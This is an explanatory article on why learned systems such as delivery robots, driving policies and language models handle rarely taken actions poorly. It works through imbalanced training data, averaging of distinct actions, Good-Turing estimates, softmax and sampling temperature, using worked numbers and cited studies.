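# Why Learned Systems Fail on Rarely Taken Actions

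## What is a rare alternative action?

A rare alternative action is one that an automated system takes, or should take, in only a small share of situations. Examples include an emergency stop by a delivery vehicle that nearly always drives on, and a drug that a treatment-recommending program almost never suggests. The subject matters most for systems that learn their behaviour from data, such as robots, self-driving vehicles, medical decision systems and agents built on language models. Such a system can be unreliable in the alternatives even when it is reliable in the action it usually takes.

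For example, a small delivery vehicle might drive along pavements and pick one of four actions ten times a second: continue, stop, swerve left or swerve right. Its engineers have 100,000 recorded decisions by human operators, who continued in 99,900 of them, stopped in 60, swerved left in 20 and swerved right in 20. "Continue" is the usual action, and the other three, which together make up 0.1% of the record, are the rare alternatives.

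The vehicle is fictional, but actual driving datasets show a similar, though smaller, imbalance. *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA* (Kieto, 2026) trained a driving program in a simulator on 236,882 quarter-second clips. Of these, 89.47% showed straight driving, 5.85% a left turn and 4.67% a right turn, and the brake was on in 2.0%. Kieto had balanced the manoeuvres across recordings, but a 30-second recording of a turn still consists mostly of the approach and the exit. In logs from real roads, *RedLight-VLA* (Sudhakar, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) found hard braking in about 1.5% of frames and pulling away from a stop in about 2.8%.

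### Policies and how they learn

A policy is the rule a system uses to choose an action in each situation. The delivery vehicle's policy is a neural network that learned from data. For each situation, the network outputs a probability distribution over the four possible actions, so the four probabilities add up to 1. On an empty pavement, it might give 0.9990 to continuing, 0.0006 to stopping and 0.0002 to each swerve. When a child is running towards the kerb, a good policy gives nearly all the probability to stopping. The probability of action a in situation s is usually written π(a|s).

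The vehicle must still choose one action from the four probabilities. It can sample, which means choosing an action at random in proportion to the probabilities, or it can take the most likely action every time. On the empty pavement, a vehicle that takes the most likely action always continues, while one that samples stops or swerves needlessly once in 1,000 decisions on average, or about every 100 seconds.

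Always taking the most likely action also has a drawback. Suppose a parked van half hides the child, and the policy assigns a probability of 0.55 to continuing and 0.45 to stopping. A vehicle that always takes the most likely action keeps driving until stopping becomes more likely than continuing. A vehicle that samples from the same probabilities would choose to stop within five independent draws, or half a second, with probability 1 − 0.55⁵, or about 95%.

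Engineers commonly train a policy by imitation learning, in which it learns to reproduce the actions in recorded demonstrations. *Towards Balanced Behavior Cloning from Imbalanced Datasets* (Parekh, Nemlekar and Losey, 2025) describes the record as a list of pairs, each holding a situation and the action a human took there. Training adjusts the network to minimize the average of −log π(a|s) over all the pairs. This term is about 0.001 if the policy gave the recorded action a probability of 0.999, and about 7.4 if it gave 0.0006. Every pair has equal weight in the average, so the 99,900 "continue" pairs have most of the total weight, which is one reason a policy learns an action poorly from a handful of examples.

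Reinforcement learning trains a policy to obtain a high score, called reward, for the results of its actions. Its basic form needs no demonstrations. The vehicle acts, usually in a simulator, and training shifts the policy towards actions that bring more total reward. For example, a designer might award one point per metre travelled and subtract 1,000 for a collision. The policy then has to learn by trial and error that swerving can avoid the penalty. In imitation learning, an action is rare because the demonstrators seldom took it, whereas in reinforcement learning it is rare because the policy itself seldom takes it, sometimes because early attempts scored badly.

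### Unusual situations and unusual draws

The vehicle may stop because a child has run out in front of it. This unusual situation calls for an unusual action, and the policy should give "stop" a probability near 1. But the vehicle may also stop on an empty pavement, with nothing unusual around it, because the policy gave "stop" a probability of 0.0006 and that action happened to be drawn at random.

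Counting actions cannot distinguish the two cases. The overall rate of stopping is the sum, over all situations s, of how often s occurs times π(stop|s). Suppose one policy stops in exactly the 60 situations per 100,000 that need it, while another ignores its cameras and stops with probability 0.0006 everywhere. Both would stop about 60 times in 100,000 decisions, but the first would make all 60 needed stops and the second would make an average of 0.036 of them.

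Statisticians call the low-probability part of a distribution its tail. The child belongs to the tail of situations, and the stray stop to the tail of the policy's actions. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2025) provide some measurements of the tail of situations in *WOD-E2E*. They searched 6,391,012 miles of driving logs at Waymo, the robotaxi company, for difficult scenes such as construction zones, furniture in the road or another car cutting in. Automatic filters flagged 6,888 miles, about 0.1%. Human reviewers kept about 30% of those, or 0.03% of the total. Some of these scenes don't require a rare action, since slowing down is enough for many construction zones.

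Something common in the world can also be rare in the training data. The vehicle-safety engineer Koopman, in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, defines an edge case as anything that the training data under-represent or lack, however common it is on the street. A yellow raincoat is an edge case for a vehicle whose data came from dry days. So is an unfamiliar combination of familiar things, such as a stop sign on a pole that a construction worker is holding and may turn round at any moment. Koopman calls the tail of driving situations "heavy" because each situation is improbable, but there are so many that their combined risk is too large to ignore. A rare outcome can also matter more than the common ones. A record of a million lottery tickets would probably contain no grand prize, though buyers care about that outcome most, and severe crashes are missing from driving records for the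 same reason.

Koopman goes further, holding that any mistake not caused by an equipment defect means, by definition, that the vehicle encountered something it was under-trained on. That may fit a vehicle that fails to stop for the child, but it fits the stray stop badly. Even if the training data held tens of thousands of empty pavements, the vehicle would still occasionally stop at one because it samples its actions.

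### Omission, commission and poor execution

An omission is taking the usual action when a rare alternative was needed: the child runs out and the vehicle continues. A commission is taking a rare alternative when the usual action was right: the pavement is empty and the vehicle swerves left into the road. Poor execution is choosing the right alternative and carrying it out badly. A car door opens, the vehicle swerves right as it should, but it turns too sharply and hits a wall. (A swerve where a stop was needed combines omission and commission, since the needed action is missing and an unneeded one has taken its place.)

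Sudhakar and colleagues measured close counterparts of all three definitions at real traffic lights by comparing the path a driving model planned with the path the human driver then took. In 7.3% of the eligible red-light cases, the planned path crossed the stop line while the human stayed behind it. In 3.2% of the eligible green-light cases, the model planned to slow almost to a stop while the human drove on. Its planned speed at the stop line was wrong by 0.816 metres per second on average, which is a rough measure of execution. The red-light measure does not match its definition exactly, because it counts a plan that brakes for the light but stops half a metre past the line as a crossing, even though the model chose the right action and executed it badly.

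Reducing one kind of failure can increase another. The same researchers gave rare braking and launching more weight in training, and also trained the model to output the state of the light and the position of the stop line. Red-light crossings fell to 6.8% and the speed error to 0.712 metres per second, but false stops at green rose to 3.9%.

### Why 99.9% accuracy is uninformative

Suppose the engineers test the delivery vehicle on its 100,000 recorded decisions and count how often it picks the action that the operator took. A vehicle that always continues is right 99,900 times, so its accuracy is 99.9%. Very different vehicles earn the same score:

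| Policy | Needed alternatives taken | Omissions | Commissions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always continues | 0 of 100 | 100 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Takes every needed alternative, plus 100 needless ones | 100 of 100 | 0 | 100 | 99.9% |
| Misses half, and adds 50 needless ones | 50 of 100 | 50 | 50 | 99.9% |

The score shows that 100 choices were wrong, but not what they were. It also doesn't measure how well an action is carried out, because a stop counts as a stop no matter how late the brakes come on.

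Driving researchers use a vehicle much like the one in the first row as a baseline. *NAVSIM* (2024), which introduced a widely used test for driving policies, includes an agent that always holds its speed and heading. On a dataset of 120 hours of driving, this agent scored 79% on a measure that combines collisions, staying on the road, progress, safety margins and comfort, compared with 91% for human drivers. The designers then removed the scenes that the agent handled well, along with those where the human driver scored low. The agent's score dropped to 22%, largely because of this selection, while the human score rose to 95%. The 79% is more informative, because it shows how little of ordinary driving requires a vehicle to react. Learned policies have since done far better on the filtered scenes, and the best now score above 90, according to *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving*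 (2026). However, the test starts every scene from the human driver's path, so it doesn't measure how well a policy recovers from its own errors.

Scores based on distance can be even more forgiving. In *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) examined nuScenes, a public dataset in which 73.9% of the driving is straight ahead. A rule that goes straight on at the current speed strayed 0.83 metres on average from the human's path. UniAD, a full driving network, strayed 1.03 metres without a reading of the vehicle's own speed and motion, and 0.46 metres when its planner and its map of the surroundings both received one. The rule therefore scored better on distance than UniAD without the reading, even though UniAD had a view of the road. But the rule planned a path into the kerb in 8.62% of cases, compared with 1.93% for that version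 of UniAD.

### Predictability

Predictability is how well people can tell in advance what a system will do, including when and how it will fail. Laws and safety standards call for it in various forms. It differs from determinism, which means always giving the same output for the same input. The delivery vehicle becomes deterministic, at least in principle, if it always takes the most likely action, but its engineers may still not know which combination of wet leaves and low sun makes the policy switch from "continue" to "swerve left".

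*Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023) formalizes this by defining unpredictability as the lowest average error that any predictor with a fixed amount of data and computing can reach when it forecasts how well the system will perform. With no limit on the predictor, a deterministic system has an unpredictability of zero. In practice, finding the perfect predictor for an arbitrary system is intractable. Random behavior can still be partly predictable. Nobody can tell which decision on an empty pavement will produce a stray swerve, but anyone who has the policy's probabilities can tell that about four in 10,000 will.

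Switching off sampling does not guarantee identical results either. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran agents built on 15 language models through assistant and customer-service tasks, five times per task. They set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to zero for all but the reasoning models, which do not offer that setting. Agents still often succeeded at a task on one run and failed at it on another. With sampling off, the remaining sources of variation include rounding differences in the arithmetic and changes in server load.

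A system's average failure rate is also separate from how predictable its failures are. *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* illustrates this with six imaginary self-driving systems, all with the same average performance of 62.5%. One does worse as the road gets more winding, another does worse as the fog thickens, and two show no simple pattern. A passenger can keep the first car off mountain roads but has no comparable precaution for the two without a simple pattern. A predictable system can also perform badly. A delivery vehicle that always continues is easy to predict, but it will hit every child who runs out in front of it. The paper therefore recommends seeking predictability and good performance together.

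Rabanser and colleagues use "predictability" more narrowly, to mean whether a system's stated confidence matches its success. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) separates this into two parts: whether the confidence is correct, and whether it distinguishes successes from failures. The always-continue vehicle could report 99.9% confidence at every decision, which would be exactly right on average over the record but would give no warning before any of the 100 failures.

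People's impressions of a system are not a safe guide either. *Perceived System Predictability* (2026) uses the term "perceived predictability" for a user's sense of being able to foresee a system's behaviour. Someone who has watched 1,000 correct decisions in a row may well feel able to predict the next one. But if situations that need an alternative action arise independently, at a rate of one in 1,000 decisions, a vehicle that can only continue has a 37% chance of making 1,000 correct decisions in a row.

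## Why does training data teach rare actions so poorly?

The delivery vehicle's record holds 99,900 examples of "continue" and 20 swerves in each direction. A policy trained on that record can fail at swerving for several reasons, and fixing one may not fix the others. Getting the swerves wrong barely changes the average error that training minimizes. Twenty examples also give only a rough estimate of when and how to swerve. And some kinds of policy blend left and right swerves into driving straight ahead.

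### The usual action dominates the average

Imitation learning minimizes the average of −log π(a|s), called the loss. Before training, the vehicle's network might give each of the four actions a probability of 0.25, for an average loss of 1.386. Suppose it then learns only how common each action is, and in every situation gives each action a probability equal to its share of the record. Its average loss falls to 0.0089. A perfect policy would have a loss of 0, so more than 99% of the possible improvement comes from learning four frequencies. Learning when to stop or swerve can reduce the loss by at most the remaining 0.0089.

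Parekh and colleagues turn this into a general bound. If behaviour i makes up a share ρᵢ of the data and has an average loss of Lᵢ, the overall loss L is the sum of ρᵢLᵢ over all behaviours. No term is negative, so none can exceed the total, which means Lᵢ ≤ L/ρᵢ. Left swerves have a share of 0.0002, so an overall loss of 0.001, which looks excellent, still allows a loss as high as 5 on them. A policy with that loss typically gives the needed swerve a probability of about 0.7%.

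The bound describes the worst case, so the researchers also ran experiments with a simulated robot arm. In one, the arm had to pick up a block from the left, middle or right of a table. They first trained it on 21 demonstrations for each position, then cut one position to 9 and raised the other two to 27, which kept the total at 63. Success at the position with fewer demonstrations fell significantly in all three versions of the test. The same happened with opening a drawer and moving a slider when they changed the split from 15 demonstrations each to 10 and 20. However, cutting a behaviour's share also cut its number of examples, so these experiments cannot separate the effect of low weight from that of having little data.

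An obvious remedy is to give the rare examples more weight. Parekh and colleagues found that weighting each behaviour equally raised success in both tests, but they note that equal weights may not be enough when one behaviour is harder to learn. For example, a robot learning both to drop a ball into a large bin and to throw one at a moving target may still learn the throw badly.

For the delivery vehicle, equal weighting would make each of the 20 left swerves count about 5,000 times as much as each "continue". Any accidental features of those examples would also count that much more. If the sun was low in 15 of them, the policy might learn to swerve left when the sun is low.

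### Estimates from 20 examples

The standard error of an average measures how far the average typically is from the true value. It equals the standard deviation of the individual measurements divided by the square root of their number. Suppose the operators' steering angles vary with a standard deviation of 10 degrees within each kind of action. The average angle then has a standard error of 10/√20, or 2.2 degrees, for left swerves, and 10/√99,900, or 0.03 degrees, for "continue". The error for left swerves is about 71 times as large. Because of the square root, halving it would take four times as many examples, or 80, and matching "continue" would take 99,900.

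The same applies to estimates of how often an action occurs. The count of 20 left swerves has a standard error of about 4.5, or 22% of the count. For "continue", the standard error is 0.01% of the count.

Both calculations optimistically assume that the examples are independent. The vehicle makes ten decisions a second, so 20 recorded decisions might come from two swerves of one second each. The standard error of the average angle would then be closer to 10/√2, or 7.1 degrees. The vehicle would also have to learn from those two swerves how to avoid car doors, dogs and fallen bins, in sun and in rain.

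### The curse of rarity

Rarity also makes training erratic. At each small step of training, the program draws a batch of examples and calculates the gradient, the direction to adjust the network's parameters to reduce the loss on that batch. A batch of 256 random examples from the vehicle's record contains 0.05 left swerves on average, so about 95% of batches contain none and do nothing to teach that action. When a batch does contain one, the swerve makes up 1/256 of it, roughly 20 times its share of the whole record.

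To study this variability, Liu and Feng (2024), in *Curse of rarity for autonomous vehicles*, compare two estimates of the gradient from the same batch. One uses every example, and the other sets the contribution of normal events to zero, leaving only rare critical events. They prove that, under two conditions, both estimates are right on average, but the variance of the first is at least 10ʳ times that of the second, where the rarity r is −log₁₀ of the probability of a critical event. Left swerves have a rarity of 3.7, so the factor is at least about 5,000.

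One condition is that the contributions of normal examples cancel out on average, and the other is that normal and critical examples have gradients of the same typical size. Under these conditions, normal examples provide no information about which way to adjust the network but add nearly all of the noise. The conditions fit Liu and Feng's application, in which they train simulated traffic to provoke dangerous situations and ordinary driving has little to teach. They fit the delivery vehicle less well. Its "continue" examples do teach it something early in training, and once it has learned to continue, their gradients shrink and they add less noise. Even without that noise, the signal from left swerves would vary from batch to batch with a standard deviation of 4.4 times its average, because most batches contain no left swerves.

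Liu and Feng attribute the problem to rarity combined with the very large number of variables that describe a driving scene. They argue that the shape of the distribution is not essential, whereas Koopman stresses that driving situations have a heavy tail. In safety-critical perception, Liu and Feng write, common cases often outnumber rare ones by more than a million to one, while existing rebalancing methods usually cope with ratios below a thousand to one. The problem gets worse as a vehicle drives more safely, because it meets fewer critical events to learn from. In reinforcement learning, a rarely tried action also tends to get an unreliable value estimate, which can be far too high.

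They propose three approaches. Developers can collect or generate more rare events and train on them, for example by comparing what human drivers did with what the software would have done. They can build models that generalize from little data, as people do when they learn to drive in under 100 hours. Or they can make critical situations less frequent, with defensive driving rules or roadside sensors.

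Koopman doubts the first approach because there are too many kinds of rare event to collect and because retraining on a known one may fail. He cites a *Wired* report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help train Waymo's vehicles to stop for school buses. He speculates that the training failed because it is hard to find the data that would correct a recurring error when a single network is trained to turn camera images into steering.

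### Averaging distinct actions

The delivery vehicle chooses from four actions, so its policy can split the probability between left and right. Many robots and vehicles instead use a network that outputs one number, such as a steering angle. Training minimizes the squared difference between that number and the operator's choice.

Suppose a bin stands in the middle of the pavement. In 20 recorded cases the operator steered 30 degrees to the left, and in 20 otherwise identical cases 30 degrees to the right. If left is negative and the network outputs an angle x, the average squared error is ½(x + 30)² + ½(x − 30)² = x² + 900. This is lowest at x = 0, so training favours driving straight into the bin. Steering 30 degrees left, as the operator did in half the cases, has an average squared error of 1,800, twice as high as driving straight.

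Machado and Antonelo (2026) explain in *Diffusion-2BC* that the output that minimizes squared error is generally the mean of the demonstrated actions, which may match none of them. They add that in practice a network may settle on one of the actions instead. *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) tested the problem on a robot that had to push an object around an obstacle to a target. Half of the 100 demonstrations went left and half went right, and a network trained on squared error pushed the object forward into the obstacle. In a similar case in *Behavior Transformers* (2022), the demonstrations pointed in opposite directions and the network output no movement.

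Training can also average a rare action with the usual one. If the network cannot distinguish a car door about to open from one that will stay shut, 999 examples of driving straight and one swerve of 30 degrees average to 0.03 degrees. Parekh and colleagues prove a version of this for a policy with one adjustable parameter, θ. If behaviour i alone would require the value θᵢ, training on all the behaviours gives θ = Σρᵢθᵢ, where ρᵢ is behaviour i's share of the data. A large neural network can learn different behaviours for situations it can distinguish, so it need not average them.

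How much averaging matters depends on the task. *Controlling Steering with Energy-Based Models* (2023) compared steering networks on real roads, including three difficult sections where a side road branched off. On those sections, a network that predicted a single steering value had a swerve rate of 89%, compared with 33% to 66% for networks that could represent several options. Each network drove each section only three times. The networks that could represent several options still needed no fewer interventions overall, which the study attributes to how little of the route required a choice between distinct actions.

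*Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman and colleagues, 2025) found even less sign of averaging. It compared single-output networks with generative policies, which produce a range of possible actions, on 28 robot benchmarks. With the same network architecture, the two performed about equally on most tasks, and the generative policies did clearly better only on a few that required high precision. The paper also looked for distinct options in the generative policies' output. In one task, a robot pushes a T-shaped block and can go round either side equally well, but all the sampled paths went to the same side. Replacing a sampled action with the mean of 64 samples lowered success on this task only from 97% to 95%.

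Unlike these benchmarks, the obstacle test was designed so that the average action would fail. *MARS Policy* (2026) suggests a way to reconcile the results, observing that a robot needs to represent several valid actions only at some points in a task. A robot reaches one of those points when it has to swerve round a bin, so good average performance on ordinary tasks is weak evidence that a single-output network will swerve correctly.

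Generative policies are the usual remedy. A diffusion policy starts from random noise and refines it step by step into an action, so different noise can lead to different swerves. Machado and Antonelo trained one with an additional squared-error term, which they removed before use. On a test with several valid actions, its error was 85% lower than that of a single-output network. But *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) shows that such policies have difficulty covering widely separated actions. If a policy turns noise into actions smoothly, some noise between the values for "left" and the values for "right" must produce an action in between. The vehicle with the bin ahead can therefore still hit it, though with a smaller probability. The policy can avoid this only if a tiny change in the noise switches the action abruptly.

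### Ten robot tasks with unequal data

*Beyond the Majority* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how scarce demonstrations affect a modern robot policy. The researchers used MiniVLA, a small vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs arm movements. It had already been trained on 90 other tasks in the same simulator. They trained it further on ten tasks, once with a full set of 38 to 47 demonstrations per task and once with an imbalanced set of 5 to 46 per task. The three tasks with the most demonstrations in the imbalanced set are called head tasks, and the other seven are called tail tasks. Each success rate comes from 30 attempts under each of three random seeds.

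| Task | Demonstrations: full set | Demonstrations: imbalanced set | Success: full set | Success: imbalanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowl beside plate, onto plate | 46 | 46 | 78.9% | 56.7% |
| Bowl beside cookie box, onto plate | 47 | 28 | 78.9% | 60.0% |
| Bowl on cookie box, onto plate | 45 | 19 | 63.3% | 45.6% |
| Ketchup into basket | 42 | 15 | 67.8% | 56.7% |
| Alphabet soup into basket | 47 | 11 | 68.9% | 14.4% |
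| Push plate to front of stove | 39 | 9 | 28.9% | 25.6% |
| Bowl onto cabinet | 47 | 8 | 52.2% | 0.0% |
| Cream cheese into bowl | 39 | 7 | 41.1% | 2.2% |
| Wine bottle onto cabinet | 45 | 6 | 30.0% | 4.4% |
| Wine bottle onto rack | 38 | 5 | 11.1% | 0.0% |

Average success fell from 74% to 54% on the head tasks and from 43% to 15% on the tail tasks. The number of demonstrations of each task does not fully explain these declines. Success at pushing the plate fell by only about three percentage points with 9 demonstrations left, while success on the first task fell by 22 points although it kept all 46, so demonstrations of the other tasks must have helped it. The imbalanced set also had only 154 demonstrations rather than 435. Part of the decline may therefore come from having less data overall, and training on a balanced set of 154 would have tested this.

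The researchers then tried resampling, the standard remedy for imbalance, in which training draws scarce examples more often. They drew from each task with probability proportional to n^q, where n is the task's number of demonstrations. Setting q = 1 keeps the original imbalance, while at q = 0 all tasks would be drawn equally often. At q = 0.25, the strongest setting they tried, training drew the rarest task 57% as often as the most common one, up from 11%. Average success was 26.5% without resampling, 25.1% at both q = 0.75 and q = 0.5, and 27.1% at q = 0.25.

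Resampling gives the five wine-bottle demonstrations more weight, but it adds no new bottle positions or camera views. The result suggests that these tasks needed more varied demonstrations more than they needed extra weight. This is consistent with the gains Parekh and colleagues got from reweighting, because their imbalances were mild. Every behaviour had at least 9 demonstrations, and none had more than three times as many as another.

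Zhu and colleagues split each attempt into two phases to find where the failures occurred. In the first, the arm approaches the object, and in the second it grasps or pushes the object and finishes the task. For each tail task, they divided the failure rate after training on the imbalanced set by the rate after training on the full set. In the task of placing the bowl on the cabinet, the arm failed to reach the bowl in 10.0% of attempts after training on the full set and 93.3% after training on the imbalanced set, a ratio of 9.3. Over the seven tail tasks, the geometric mean of this ratio was 4.0 for the first phase and 1.6 for the second, counting only attempts that had got past the first. The researchers conclude that scarce data mainly damages spatial reasoning, meaning the policy's ability to locate an object relative to the arm.

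The fourfold figure partly reflects a low starting point. According to the per-task results, failures in the approach rose from an average of 13% of attempts to 44%, while failures in the second phase rose from about 51% of the remaining attempts to 81%. Both rates rose by about 30 percentage points, but a failure rate of 51% cannot quadruple. The approach clearly got much worse, but the evidence that it worsened more than the rest of the task depends on comparing ratios. Some failures in either phase may also come from small errors that build up over successive movements.

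The remedy is better evidence for the diagnosis. The researchers extracted the approach phase from head-task demonstrations and replaced the object with one from a tail task, so an arm that had reached for a bowl now reached for a wine bottle. They labelled these clips with instructions such as "approach the wine bottle", and reworded the original instructions to begin the same way. Average success rose from 26.5% to 36.1% in simulation. It rose from 39.1% to 54.1% on a real robot with six tasks and 4 to 20 demonstrations of each.

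Neither part of the remedy worked alone. Success was 26.0% with only the new wording and 26.9% with only the new clips. It rose from 28.8% with 3 added clips per task to 36.1% with 6, then fell to 32.0% with 9, possibly because too many clips that end at the approach distort the training data in a new way.

### Falling back on the frequent movement

A policy that has not learned a rare task well still has to output some movement. In *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested which movement it outputs. They placed an object on each side of a container. One task was to move the left object into the container, and the other was to move the right object into it. Training included 1, 2, 5, 10 or 20 times as many demonstrations of the left task as of the right.

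The researchers then instructed the policy to move the right object and compared the probabilities it gave to moving left and moving right. As the imbalance grew, the preference for left grew too, and the arm first moved towards the wrong object in a larger share of attempts. Hiding the relevant parts of the image strengthened the preference for left. The preference reversed when the researchers made the right task the frequent one, so it did not come from a general bias of the arm towards one side.

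In this experiment, the system performed the usual action instead of the rare one it had learned poorly, so the failure was an omission. Chen and colleagues therefore argue that scarce data is only part of the problem, because movements learned from frequent tasks also compete with the correct one. However, they acknowledge that their experiment measures the two effects together, because they created the imbalance by removing demonstrations of the rare task.

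Their remedy trains the policy to depend more on the image. At each training step, the program finds the 10% of the image most relevant to both the instruction and the movement, and hides it. The policy predicts one movement from the full image and another from the masked one. The program subtracts 0.3 times the masked-image prediction from the full-image prediction and trains the policy so that the result matches the demonstration. The weight of this extra training ranges from zero for the most common task to full for the rarest.

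The researchers tested the method on the same ten tasks, using their own training runs and 675 attempts per task. MiniVLA's average success rate rose from 40.8% to 53.0%. On the task with five demonstrations, placing the wine bottle on the rack, success rose from 0.0% to 2.4%, compared with 26.2% after ordinary training on the full set's 38 demonstrations. The gain averaged 14 percentage points on the seven tasks with at least eight demonstrations but 7 points on the three with fewer, even though the method applied the most extra training to the tasks with the fewest demonstrations.

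Demonstrations of other tasks can also lower a task's success rate. In these runs, the success rate on the most common task was 68.4% after ordinary training on the imbalanced set, but only 56.6% after training on the full set, which contained just as many demonstrations of that task. Chen and colleagues attribute this to interference between tasks that share one policy.

### Estimating what the data never showed

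Some situations are so rare that the training data contain no example of them. Alan Turing found a way to estimate how common such situations are, which the statistician I. J. Good published in 1953. The Good–Turing method estimates the probability that the next observation will be of a new kind by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the total number of observations.

Suppose the engineers sort the vehicle's 20 left swerves by cause and treat them as separate events. They find 7 car doors, 5 dogs, 3 cyclists, 2 bins, 1 ladder, 1 burst pipe and 1 runaway pram. Three causes appear only once, so the estimated chance that the next left swerve will have a new cause is 3/20, or 15%.

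This works because each of the 20 swerves can be removed in turn and its cause checked against the other 19. If the removed swerve was for a dog, four other dogs remain, but if it was for the ladder, the cause would have been new to someone who had seen only the other 19. Repeating this for all 20 gives a new cause three times.

Let pᵢ be the probability of cause i. The chance that cause i appears exactly once in n swerves is npᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Summing over all causes gives the expected number seen once, and dividing by n gives Σpᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Each term is the chance that cause i is absent from n − 1 swerves and then causes the next one, so the sum is the probability that the next swerve after n − 1 has a new cause. For large n, this is close to the probability after n swerves.

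*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) cites results showing that the estimate's error shrinks roughly as 1/√n. With 20 swerves, 1/√n is 0.22, which is larger than the estimate of 0.15, so the engineers should treat the estimate as a rough guide. The estimate also depends on how they sort the causes. If they had split the dogs into five breeds, eight causes would have been seen once and the estimate would have been 0.40.

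### Facts that appear only once

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to false statements by language models. The result concerns arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which no pattern in the data can predict. The paper defines the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. By the Good–Turing argument, this rate estimates how often the model will face a question whose answer it has never seen. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training text, a base model, which has learned only to match that text, should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

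The exact theorem subtracts three corrections from the singleton rate. The first is 2 divided by the smallest number of possible wrong answers, or 2/364 for birthdays. The second is (35 + 6 ln N)/√N, where N is the number of training examples. The third measures how much the model's probabilities differ from the frequencies in the text, and is usually small for base models. If the third correction is zero and the singleton rate is 20%, the theorem guarantees an error rate of at least about 8% with a million examples and 18% with 100 million.

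Despite the theorem, a model can avoid such errors by answering "I don't know", and later stages of training can encourage that. Kalai and Vempala also point out that there is no statistical reason for a model to make such errors on facts that follow a rule, such as sums, or that appear many times. Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, proved that more data alone cannot eliminate the errors as long as the model makes statements that are absent from its training data. Their proof assumes that nothing in the data helps to tell which unseen statements are true.

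These results apply to actions only by analogy, because the right action usually follows a pattern. A vehicle that has learned to go round bins and prams may well go round a ladder it has never seen. The 15% in the swerve example therefore estimates how often a swerve will have a new cause, and the vehicle could handle all of those cases or none. The analogy fits best where the right action depends on an arbitrary local custom. One of Koopman's examples is the "Pittsburgh left", in which a driver turning left at a newly green light goes ahead of the oncoming traffic. A vehicle can't work out that custom from the layout of the junction, so it needs examples from places where drivers follow it.

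## Why does a trained system keep some probability on actions it should never take?

The delivery vehicle's policy still gives swerving a small probability on an empty pavement, no matter how many empty pavements are in its record. This probability comes partly from the formula that turns the network's output into probabilities, and partly from the way training scores them. Engineers can reduce it or set it to zero, but doing so can also remove rare actions that the vehicle needs.

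### The softmax function

The network's last step gives each action a score, called a logit, which can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function then converts the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is the score of action i, and the sum runs over all the actions. The exponential of any finite number is greater than zero, so every action gets some probability. (A computer does round a small enough value to zero, but in the common 32-bit number format this takes a score about 100 below the best one.)

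The probabilities depend only on the gaps between scores. If "continue" has a probability of 0.9990 and a left swerve has 0.0002, their scores are 8.5 apart. Reducing the swerve's probability to one in a billion would take a gap of 20.7, and reducing it to zero would take an infinite gap.

A language model works the same way, except that its actions are tokens (words or pieces of words) and it chooses among tens of thousands of them at each step. In *Sparse Text Generation*, Martins, Marinho and Martins (2020) trained language models with entmax, an alternative to softmax that can output exact zeros. In one version, an option gets all the probability if its score is at least 1 higher than every other option's. For two options whose scores differ by 1, softmax would give 73% and 27%. People rated the stories and conversations from entmax as more engaging and coherent, but softmax remains the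 standard choice.

### Why training avoids zeros

Imitation learning minimizes the average of −log π(a|s), the cross-entropy loss, and developers first train language models on text in the same way. If the policy gives zero probability to even one action that an operator then takes, the average loss is infinite, however good the other predictions are. Keeping a probability of 0.0002 on a swerve the operator never makes adds only about 0.0002 to the loss at each decision, so a little probability on every action prevents an infinite loss while barely raising the average.

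Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) argue in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that a model can score well on new text in two ways. It can learn exactly which words are impossible in each context, which is very hard, or it can hedge by leaving some probability on every word. They suggest that models hedge partly because developers often train them on each text only once, so the text at nearly every training step is new.

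Training also lowers an action's score more slowly as the action's probability falls. Each time the operator continues, the training step lowers the score of a left swerve in proportion to the swerve's current probability. At a probability of 0.0002, the reduction is 1,250 times smaller than it was at 0.25. Suppose training adjusted the scores of two actions directly, with a fixed learning rate, and every example showed the first action. The second action's probability would fall roughly in proportion to 1/t after t steps, so halving it again would take about as many steps as all the training so far.

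### Temperature

Engineers can change the probabilities after training by adjusting the temperature, T, which divides every score before the softmax:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Sampling at temperature T raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the power 1/T. If two actions have probabilities of 99.9% and 0.1%, their ratio is 999 to 1. At a temperature of 2, the ratio becomes √999, or about 32 to 1, and the rare action's probability rises to 3.1%. At a temperature of 0.5, the ratio becomes 999², or about a million to 1.

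| Temperature | Probability of the rare action |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0001% |
| 0.7 | 0.005% |
| 1.0 | 0.1% |
| 1.3 | 0.5% |
| 2.0 | 3.1% |

A temperature of zero would mean dividing by zero, so at that setting software always takes the most likely action, which is called greedy decoding.

Temperature has a stronger effect when there are many options. Suppose a language model gives one sensible token a probability of 99% and spreads the remaining 1% evenly over 50,000 bad ones. At a temperature of 0.7, the bad tokens have a combined probability of about 0.001%, but at 1.3 it rises to 26%.

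In *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling*, La Rosa (2026) found a similar collapse in some models but not others. He tested 13 small open-weight language models on 50 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark, with three tries at each. When the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.3, six models lost 17 to 38 percentage points of accuracy, and the other seven lost at most 10. The six lost accuracy mainly because many more of their outputs ran to the length limit or never stated an answer, and rarely because they chose wrong answers more often. Most default temperatures lie between 0.6 and 1.0, and only one of the 13 models had lost much accuracy by 1.0.

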